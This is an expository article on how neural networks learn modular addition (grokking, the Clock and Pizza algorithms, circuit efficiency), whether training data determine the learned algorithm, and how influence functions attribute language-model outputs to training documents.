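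The best-known network for this task is a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Based on its dimensions, it has about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up more than 7 million bits, over 80 times as much as the full table.

Most of those bits have nothing to do with addition. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out that weights are full of incompressible random detail left over from their starting values and from chance during training. So before compressing their own networks, they blurred the weights as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set amount. The compressed networks were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simple methods. But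 even shrinking 7 million bits by a factor of 40 would leave about 180,000, twice as many as the table takes.

Someone who understands what the weights do can give a much shorter description of them. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve the task in a simple two-layer network, so a short program could print them all.

### Late success on new sums

Nanda's team trained their transformer on a random 30% of the sums, using weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at each update. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. But after about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the roughly 8,900 held-out sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in similar small transformers.

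A table of the training sums can't explain the late success, and neither can a lack of space. At the 3.5 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could have stored the training answers about 30 times over. So the first premise of Zakai's argument, that the data are too large to store whole, is false here, but the network still learned a general algorithm.

### Addition by rotation

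The algorithm places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle

*w*ₖ*a* = 2π*ka*/113

so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle *k* times. Nanda and colleagues found that their network uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its first layer of weights converts *a* and *b* into the sine and cosine of their angles at each frequency.

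The middle layers then combine these values using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*

In effect, the network starts at the angle of *a* and rotates by the angle of *b*. It doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 120 and 7 are at the same point on the circle.

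Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a third identity:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) · cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) · sin *wc*

This cosine is 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds the cosines for the five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer has a cosine of 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. When the cosines for all five frequencies are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6. This is an example of interference, in which the waves reinforce each other at the right answer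 and partly cancel everywhere else.

Neurons don't multiply sines and cosines exactly, so the network needs many neurons to do it well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two-layer networks with 512 neurons, mostly on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, usually the one that was strongest and best aligned in its random starting weights. Each neuron's signal is noisy, but the neurons that share a frequency are evenly spread around the circle, so their errors cancel in the total. Other networks combine the angles differently, using a method nicknamed the Pizza to distinguish it from the Clock described here.

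### Testing the explanation by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues tested their account by removing parts of the network or replacing them with the formulas. The output of the final weights depends almost entirely on ten combinations of the 512 neurons, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The activity of 433 neurons closely fits a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The table gives the loss after each change, where lower is better.

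| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten combinations of neurons | 5.27 |
| For comparison, guessing at random | 4.73 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network significantly worse, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies improved it, presumably because the rest was mostly left over from memorising sums.

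These results meet the conditions for evidence of a general algorithm fairly well. Splitting the scores into waves is a fixed linear operation, so a flexible mapping can't have supplied the arithmetic, and the network answers held-out sums correctly. The interventions remove or replace components rather than swap values between two inputs. But replacing 433 neurons with formulas is also a demanding test, because the formulas have to be right for every pair of numbers.

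The researchers also replaced all 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each addition problem, with the sum of five cosines, each multiplied by a fitted strength. The loss fell to 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, and five strengths at 32 bits each take 160. So about 180 bits, plus the formula itself, specify a procedure with a slightly lower loss than the network with its 227,000 weights.

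Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues looked for the rule in earlier versions of the network. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums without using those frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation algorithm gradually took over on the training sums, though accuracy on new sums hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and the network suddenly began to get new sums right. The sudden improvement therefore followed a slow internal change, during which the network contained both a table and a rule.

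### Why training replaces the table

Once a network gets every training sum right, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. In effect, training then minimises

prediction loss + *α* · ½ · (sum of the squared weights)

where *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the network contains both a memorising circuit and a general one, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

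A simulation with two circuits of adjustable strength produced a delay before the network improved on new cases only when the general circuit was both more efficient than the other and learned more slowly. When the general circuit was less efficient, the simulated network never improved on new cases. When both circuits were learned equally fast, it improved right away.

A table needs another entry for every new sum, while the rule stays the same, so there should be a critical dataset size above which the rule becomes more efficient than the table. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on so many real sums that they used the rule almost exclusively. As the number of examples grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to stay equally confident, but the networks that used the rule did not.

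They also used the theory to make a prediction that nobody had tested. They took networks that had learned the rule from all 12,769 sums and continued training them on a small subset of those sums. Although the subset was consistent with the rule, networks trained on a small enough subset lost the rule and went back to memorising. Their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. As predicted, this happened at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. The researchers call this ungrokking, and they also found it on many other arithmetic tasks.

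Of 200 networks trained from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, somewhat above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums. One network stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million passes through the data before it reached 100%.

The critical size depends on how training starts. Networks that already had the rule fell to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch reached 70% with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", but it still gives a rough idea of how much space the rule takes up in a network's weights. A table of 800 to 2,000 answers takes about 5,500 to 13,600 bits, so the rule seems to take on the order of a hundred times as much space in weights as the 72 bits it takes in Python. This conversion is loose because weight decay penalises the size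 of the weights, not the number of bits.

A network with small weights can still store a lot of fine detail, so DeMoss and colleagues measured compressed size directly. It rose while their networks memorised and fell as the networks began to generalise. Networks trained without any penalty stayed large when compressed and never generalised. This is the best evidence here that the move from table to rule is compression.

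Weight decay may not be the only cause. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar penalty, but Varma and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have, although grokking then takes longer. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists several rival explanations. In one, a network starts with very large weights, fits the training set quickly, and generalises only after weight decay has slowly shrunk them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for the wave pattern to form at all. Most of these accounts differ over what causes the delay, and they are compatible with the rule eventually needing smaller weights than the table.

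### How large a network must be to grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether grokking begins at the size where a network first has room for its whole training set. One might expect this because a smaller network can't memorise the set first. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 57 modulo 113, because 2 × 57 is 114, which is one more than 113. They used ten primes from 97 to 139, trained on half of the possible divisions, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

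They first measured capacity with random answers, as Morris and colleagues had done, and found about 0.785 bits per weight, far below the earlier figure of 3.5. They trained the networks with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Both may have reduced how much the networks stored. At 0.785 bits per weight, storing the 6,328 training answers modulo 113 would take about 55,000 weights.

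For several primes, the smallest networks that got nearly everything right, including new divisions, had slightly fewer weights than this. They apparently had too few weights to store a table of the training answers, but enough for a method that also covered the other half. For these networks, then, the rule is slightly smaller than the table even when measured in weights.

Somewhat larger networks had enough room to memorise but still generalised without delay, which is further evidence against the view that networks generalise only once their capacity is full. Song and Ye explain this as a competition between two timescales: the number of passes a network needs to fit random answers with the same information content as the training set, and the number it needs to get new divisions right. If memorising takes longer, the network learns the rule first and there is no delay.

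Memorising gets much faster as networks grow. If *f* is the share of a network's capacity that the training set would fill, the time was roughly

12 · exp(11.1 · *f*)

passes through the data. A network that would be half full needs about 3,100 passes, but one that would be only a tenth full needs 37. The time to generalise also falls with size, but less steeply, so above a certain size memorising comes first and the network groks.

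Across the ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than the crossing point. This offset changed with the training settings, so anyone using the method would have to recalibrate it for each new set-up. The time to generalise is also not a pure measure of generalisation, because the network may be memorising at the same time.

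The fitted formulas also implied that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size would grok in all ten runs. Larger primes have more divisions to memorise, and a network large enough to memorise them quickly would also find the rule quickly. When Song and Ye tried larger primes, they found five cases of consistent grokking at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The limit is therefore only approximate, as their uncertainty range of 149 to 193 suggests. A network can thus learn the rule without first memorising a table.

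### When more training brings memorisation back

Longer training doesn't always favour the rule. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when transformers trained on sets of related tasks memorise those tasks and when they learn to handle any task of that kind.

In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The network received a series of draws from one urn and had to predict the next. A memorising predictor stores the mixes of all the urns in the training set and bases its prediction on those that best fit the draws so far. A generalising predictor allows for any mix and uses only the colour counts from the draws so far. With eight colours, if 4 of the first 10 balls are red, it gives red a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 28%. The memorising predictor does better on urns from the training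 set but worse on new ones.

The memorising predictor also takes more bits to describe, because it must include every urn. The researchers estimated the complexity of each predictor by compressing its code and data with ordinary compression programs. They then modelled the network as a mixture of both predictors. After *N* training steps on *D* tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

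*η* = *γ* · *N*¹⁻ᵅ · Δ*L*(*D*) − Δ*K*(*D*)

Here Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is its extra complexity, adjusted by an exponent *β* that reflects the strength of the network's bias towards simplicity. If *η* is zero, both predictors have equal weight. Only *α*, *β* and *γ* have to be fitted to the network's behaviour.

With many tasks, the complexity term is large and the network generalises, while with few tasks it soon memorises. In between, it first generalises and then shifts to memorising as *N* grows, the reverse of grokking. In modular addition, the table and the rule both get every training sum right, so more training gives the table no advantage to offset its greater complexity. With the urns, the memorising predictor predicts better on every training task, and this advantage adds up until it outweighs the extra complexity.

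The formula matched the networks' predictions closely, including under conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues hadn't used to fit it. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the *R*² was 0.97 for a version with linear regression tasks. Widening the networks made them memorise more, which the fitted formula represents as a weaker preference for simplicity.

These results are about behaviour, since the researchers didn't look at the weights. A network could match the counting rule's predictions without counting, so the results are weaker evidence for a particular algorithm than the experiments on modular addition. The researchers also assume a simple relationship between the length of a program and how hard it is for a transformer to implement, which they consider a crucial limitation. They chose tasks where two predictors explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour.

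### What the cases have in common

In all of these experiments, a short procedure fits the training data as well as stored cases do, or nearly as well. The researchers generated the data from a known rule, with no exceptions that a network would have to memorise separately. There are also enough different examples that storing them would take more space than the rule, and something in training favours the more compact option, whether weight decay or a more general preference for simplicity. If any of these conditions fails, memorising can be the better compression. Removing examples was enough to make it so in the ungrokking experiments, and it is always so for random answers.

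Language models meet these conditions for only part of what they learn, because a rule can replace a table of sums but can't give the telephone number of a particular restaurant. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter in large networks too, but they note that predicting text requires many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and that the circuits involved probably vary widely in how efficient they are and how quickly they are learned. The sharp transition in modular addition depends on there being only two kinds of circuit, an inefficient one that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly.

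## Whether the data settle which algorithm is learned

With enough sums modulo 113, a general rule is more compact than a table, but there may be several general rules a network could learn. If the training data always determined which one it learned, a complete description of the data would also describe the network, and Guest's group would be nearly right that only the data remain to be understood.

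### The case that the dataset decides

James Betker argued in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023) that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. He had trained many generative models during almost a year at OpenAI and noticed how similar the results were. Given enough weights and training time, he wrote, nearly every model trained on the same dataset "converges to the same point". Even image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. He concluded that names such as ChatGPT and Claude refer to datasets rather than weights.

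Betker gives no measurements, and his claim is about outputs. Two networks could produce the same picture by different steps. But there is some evidence that networks trained on the same data also develop similar internal structures, an idea researchers call the universality hypothesis.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on 3,363 atomic nuclei to predict properties such as binding energy from the numbers of protons and neutrons. As in modular addition, the networks received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate its size. The networks that did well on new nuclei arranged the numbers in order along a helix. A similar helix appeared when the researchers trained on values from a physicists' formula instead of measurements, so the shape seems to come from a regularity in the data. Stretching the helix shifted the predictions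 by a constant amount, much as one term of the formula does. However, the researchers explored only a small range of network designs, and they say larger changes can produce different general algorithms.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known evidence that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms comes from modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 80% of the 3,481 sums modulo 59 and kept only the networks that got every held-out sum right. Some of these used the rotation algorithm that Nanda's team had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock, and others used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

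Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. To add 1 and 3, the Clock adds their angles, which gives the point at 4 on the rim. The Pizza takes the point halfway between 1 and 3, which is inside the circle in the direction of 2. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint is in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 are on the line from 2 to 8. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so a network can divide the disc into thin slices and give the answer for the slice that contains the midpoint.

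This doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The same weakness appears in the scores that the algorithms give to a possible answer *c* at frequency *w*:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm shrinks every score towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Networks compensate by using several circles at different frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

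The Pizza uses simpler arithmetic than the Clock. It needs only an average and an absolute value, which ordinary layers compute easily. The Clock must multiply values from *a* by values from *b*, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens.

Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the algorithms apart. In one, they compared the effect on a score of slightly changing the network's representation of *a* with the effect of making the same change to *b*. The effects are identical if the network only averages the two, but usually differ if it multiplies them, because the effect of changing one then depends on the value of the other. Another test measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same distance between *a* and *b*. This measure, called distance irrelevance, is 0 if the score depends only on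 that distance and close to 1 if distance hardly matters. The researchers also deleted all but the three strongest circles.

| Test | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of *a* and *b* | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between *a* and *b*. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

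To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where the network always weights both numbers equally, to 1, the normal setting. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock. The transition was sharp, and it came at a higher strength in wider networks. Chance also played a part, because at a width of 1,024 with normal attention, a Pizza appeared only after several tries. The task and the kind of training examples stayed the same throughout.

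The Clock and the Pizza aren't the only possible algorithms. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on nearly perfect circles. Others arranged them in lines or complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms for later study. But their cutoff for a circle was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have used slightly imperfect versions of the Clock or the Pizza.

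### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues replied that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one split a problem into smaller ones. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both. To add modulo 91, one can therefore add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then find the number that fits both results.

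A prime such as 59 can't be split like this, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate clues. At each frequency, neurons respond to the right answer and others near it on that frequency's circle. Different frequencies group the answers differently, and only the right answer is in every group.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By one of its theorems, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give at least a 90% chance that the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus of a million, 13 are enough. The number of frequencies in the trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether they were designed like Zhong's Clock or Pizza networks or had no attention. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, the networks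 tended to learn frequencies that divide it.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the details of the two algorithms differ. They compare them to versions of a search program that store their lists in different ways, so the machine code differs but the strategy is the same. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They downloaded Zhong's own Clock and Pizza networks and examined the values that reach the neurons after attention. In both networks, these values formed the flat disc of midpoints expected of a Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs gave almost the same results.

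But when a network without attention received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its values formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four dimensions here instead of the disc's two. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same family, because flattening the torus in the right way produces the disc.

Tests from different papers sometimes conflict about what a network is doing. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 for every network it tested on addition modulo 31, far from Zhong and colleagues' range for the Pizza. These values don't prove that the networks used the Clock, because Zhong and colleagues also found very high values in networks that received the numbers side by side, and the torus was later found in networks of that design.

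The same work compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between their scores for all possible answers was 0.446, about the same as between networks trained with different learning rules. We would expect a low correlation if the runs learn different frequencies, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the whole table of sums. The random starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron ends up with, as He and colleagues found.

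Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm therefore depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. The description they share predicts the number of frequencies and wouldn't fit a lookup table. Someone who only wants to know the network's answers doesn't need even that much detail. But anyone who wants to know what happens after deleting all but one circle needs the finer description, because the Pizza network then fails on nearly opposite numbers and the Clock network doesn't. The evidence suggests that, for this task, the data and the usual training methods determine the general strategy, and the network's design and random seed determine the details.

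### Two rules that fit the same examples

In modular addition, every correct algorithm gives the same answers on every possible input, so differences between the algorithms show only when someone alters the network. On most tasks, rules that fit the training data can also give different answers to new inputs, as the two programs for Chiang's file of sums do.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The data are the 31 strings of 0s and 1s with up to four symbols, including the empty string. A string is labeled "yes" if it is a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, so only 01 and 0011 qualify. One rule that fits the data is to compare the lengths of the two blocks. Another is to answer "yes" to 01 and 0011 and "no" to everything else. The rules disagree on 000111, but they agree on all 31 strings in the data,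 so more training on those strings could not show which rule is right.

A preference for short rules doesn't necessarily help. Listing the two strings takes only six symbols, which may well be shorter than instructions for comparing blocks. If the data included strings of up to 20 symbols, the list would have ten strings totalling 110 symbols, while the instructions would stay the same length. The preference would then probably favour the general rule, as it did with the sums modulo 113.

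Yang, Li and colleagues also tested how a network's design affects which rule it learns. They trained transformers to work out expressions step by step, keeping only the last digit of each result. For example, to compute (2 × 2)² + 1, the network doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16 and keeps the 6, then adds 1 to get 7. One network could read the whole solution written so far, as an ordinary language model does. The other, a recursive model, started a separate text for each subproblem, could read only that text, and passed back the answer. Both used the same six-layer architecture and learned from the same worked solutions.

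Both models were nearly always right on new expressions like those in training. On solutions 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the recursive model was right 99.3% of the time and the ordinary one 24.5%. On solutions more than five times as long as the limit, they were right 76.4% and 9.7% of the time, respectively. Guessing a digit at random would be right about 10% of the time.

The researchers then planted shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, an intermediate result in the written solution always equaled the final answer. Both networks got every new example right while this held. When it didn't, the ordinary network gave the intermediate result as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that result when it wrote the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Results were similar for five other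 shortcuts.

The ordinary network had enough capacity for the right rule. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that reads everything can imitate the recursive model with a fixed number of extra layers and a proportional increase in weights. But the ordinary network learned a different rule that also fit the training data. The recursive model couldn't learn that rule because its designers had already decided which parts of the text were relevant, so that information didn't come from the worked solutions.

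### What the data determine

A standard theorem, which Yang, Li and colleagues also prove, shows how far the data can settle a network's behaviour. Suppose *n* training examples are independent draws from one source, and every input has a definite right answer. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every rule that fits all the examples has an error rate on new examples from that source of at most

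(*L* · ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*

where *L* is the length of the rule in bits, in a code chosen before seeing the data. For a rule of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the limit is 0.7% with 99% probability. Two such rules can therefore disagree on at most 1.4% of new examples, even if they work in completely different ways.

This helps explain Betker's observation. Networks that fit the same large dataset well should behave similarly on inputs from the same source if what they have learned has a short enough description. The raw weights are too long to serve as that description. Those of Nanda's small transformer take up 7 million bits, which would put the limit above 4,800%, too high to rule anything out.

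The theorem gives no guarantee for off-distribution inputs, such as 000111 or a solution five times longer than any in training. On those inputs, the answer can depend on the network's design, which rules it tends to learn and sometimes its random seed. More varied data would help. For example, adding 000111 to the training set would rule out the list of two strings. Fewer inputs are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet, so Betker may be right about most of what its users see.

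Even complete data wouldn't determine the steps inside the network. The Clock and Pizza algorithms would both fit a training set with all 3,481 sums, so someone couldn't tell from the whole table which circles a network uses or how it will fail when one is removed.

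## Explaining behaviour by training examples and by circuits

The training data are more useful for other predictions, such as how a network would have turned out if its developers had trained it on fewer sums.

### What each explanation predicts

A data-centred explanation identifies the training examples responsible for a network's behaviour and predicts what the network would do if its developers had left them out or added more like them. An algorithm-centred explanation identifies the steps the network computes and the circuit that carries them out, and predicts what the network will do after someone edits that circuit.

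Suppose a language model gives the right telephone number for a certain restaurant. A data-centred explanation might cite three web pages that list the number. An algorithm-centred explanation might cite a group of neurons that produce the digits when the prompt contains the restaurant's name. If both explanations are right, the model should get this number wrong, but still get other restaurants' numbers right, whether it is retrained without those pages or has those neurons disabled.

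A test for convergence can therefore combine both kinds of change:

1. Retrain the network without the named examples. The behaviour should change, and the named circuit should be weaker or missing.
2. Edit the circuit in the original network. The behaviour should change in the same way and on the same inputs.
3. Repeat both steps with equally many random examples and with other parts of the same size. These changes should have little effect.
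4. Compare the edited and retrained networks on new kinds of input, where the two explanations should still lead to the same predictions.

The retraining needs several random seeds, because networks trained on the same data can differ in their internal details.

Removing single examples reveals less when a network has learned a general rule. If a network adds modulo 113 by rotation, removing hardly any single sum from its training data would make a difference, although it learned the rule entirely from sums. A list of the most important examples would therefore explain very little. A better explanation based on the training data would refer to the number of different sums, since training on too few can make a network lose the rule, as happened in the ungrokking experiments.

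### The influence function

Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model once for every document. Researchers instead estimate the result with an influence function, a method from the statistics of the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard derivation. It starts from weights *θ** that minimise the average loss over *N* training examples:

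*J*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) · [*L*(*z*₁, *θ*) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, *θ*)]

Now add an example *z* with a small weighting *ε*, so that training minimises *J*(*θ*) + *ε* · *L*(*z*, *θ*). At the lowest point, the slope is zero in every direction:

∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε* · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the list of slopes, one for each weight. As *ε* grows from zero, the lowest point moves, but this equation continues to hold. Differentiating it with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, gives

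*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ**) = 0

where *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how much the slope for each weight changes when any other weight moves. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ**)

Adding a full copy of the example means setting *ε* to 1/*N*, and removing one means −1/*N*. To find the effect on some measure *f* of the network's output, such as the log-probability of an answer, one multiplies by the slopes of *f*:

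influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ**)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ**)

The influence is positive if the weight changes that help the network predict *z* also make the answer more likely. *H*⁻¹ corrects for curvature, because the same push moves the weights further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which it gives as its prediction every time, and its loss is half the squared error. The best *w* is the average of the training numbers. If there are 100 of them with an average of 50, and someone adds 150, the slope of the loss on the new number is 50 − 150 = −100 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that *w* will rise by 100/100 = 1. The true new average is 50.99, a rise of 0.99, so the estimate is about 1% too high.

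### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss has one lowest point, that training has reached it, and that the weights shift in proportion to a small change in the training data. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the predictions matched the results of actual retraining well for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a single lowest point, but poorly for neural networks.

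Much of the mismatch arises because a neural network's loss has many minima. The formula follows one of them from the present weights, while retraining starts again from random weights and may end at another. The loss can also be flat in some directions, so *H* has no inverse. Researchers add a constant to the curvature to make it invertible, which also holds the weights close to their present values. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so if someone leaves out an example and trains to the end, much of the change in the weights comes from the extra training. In most of the networks, the errors from the straight-line assumption and from approximating the inverse were at least ten times smaller than the other discrepancies.

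Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula instead gives a good estimate of how the network would change if training gave one example more or less weight while keeping the weights and the other predictions close to their current values. This estimate is still useful for finding mislabeled examples, but it leaves out large reorganisations of the network. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and the kind of change seen in grokking. A high influence score is therefore a reason to suspect that an example matters, but it can't replace the retraining in the test for convergence.

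### Facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. For the largest model, *H* would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation that treats each layer separately and covers only the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. In most experiments, they searched at least 10 million training sequences for the ones that most influenced a given output.

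For simple facts, such as that the Consumer Price Index is a measure of inflation, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the fact itself at every model size. For mathematics, the influential sequences changed with model size. When the prompt was a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends, a top sequence for the smallest model was a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable. For the largest model, one of the top sequences worked out the average number of friends in a group of four girls. Similarly, when the prompt was part of a search program with meaningless variable names, the largest model's top sequences included the same kind of search written in another programming language.

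Few of these outputs came from a handful of sequences. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the output by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the largest model's scores for eight prompts. No sequence scored as high as 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The influence was mostly in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations, and mostly in the middle layers for mathematics and programming.

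Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare factual recall with reasoning. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple equations, the slope of a line between two points, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents of 512 tokens each by their influence on the models' answers.

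| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic reasoning questions, the answer to at least one step appeared somewhere in the documents but not in the 500 most influential ones. The influential documents for slope questions instead included program code and textbook problems that showed how to calculate a slope.

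Documents that influenced one reasoning question also tended to influence others of the same type, such as slope questions with different numbers. This mostly wasn't true of factual questions, or of control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. We would expect this if the model uses one procedure for all slopes and separate stored facts for mountains and libraries.

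Ruis and colleagues consider another explanation, that the models retrieve the answers from documents so rare that the sample missed all the important ones. They think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This is harder to explain, because one would expect the opposite from a general procedure. The researchers suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they can't rule out noise.

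They also left out the models' attention layers, where some of the reasoning may happen, and the data from fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The rankings support the claim that the models generalise from worked procedures, but even if every score were exact, the rankings wouldn't show the steps a model takes to calculate a slope. Identifying those steps would require finding the circuit that carries them out.

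### Checking the influences by retraining

Later work has weakened confidence in the method. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues checked three versions of the method, on both grammar and factual knowledge, by retraining models similar to GPT-2 on carefully divided data, using between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property in question, and the kind of relevance varied between settings. The overall pattern that Ruis and colleagues found therefore seems more reliable than any claim about a single document.

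*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how a model with 67 million weights learns grammar, and supported the results by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. The researchers warn that influence scores don't predict how large the effect of retraining will be, and that influence functions may miss groups of redundant sentences, where a model loses an ability only if all of them are removed.

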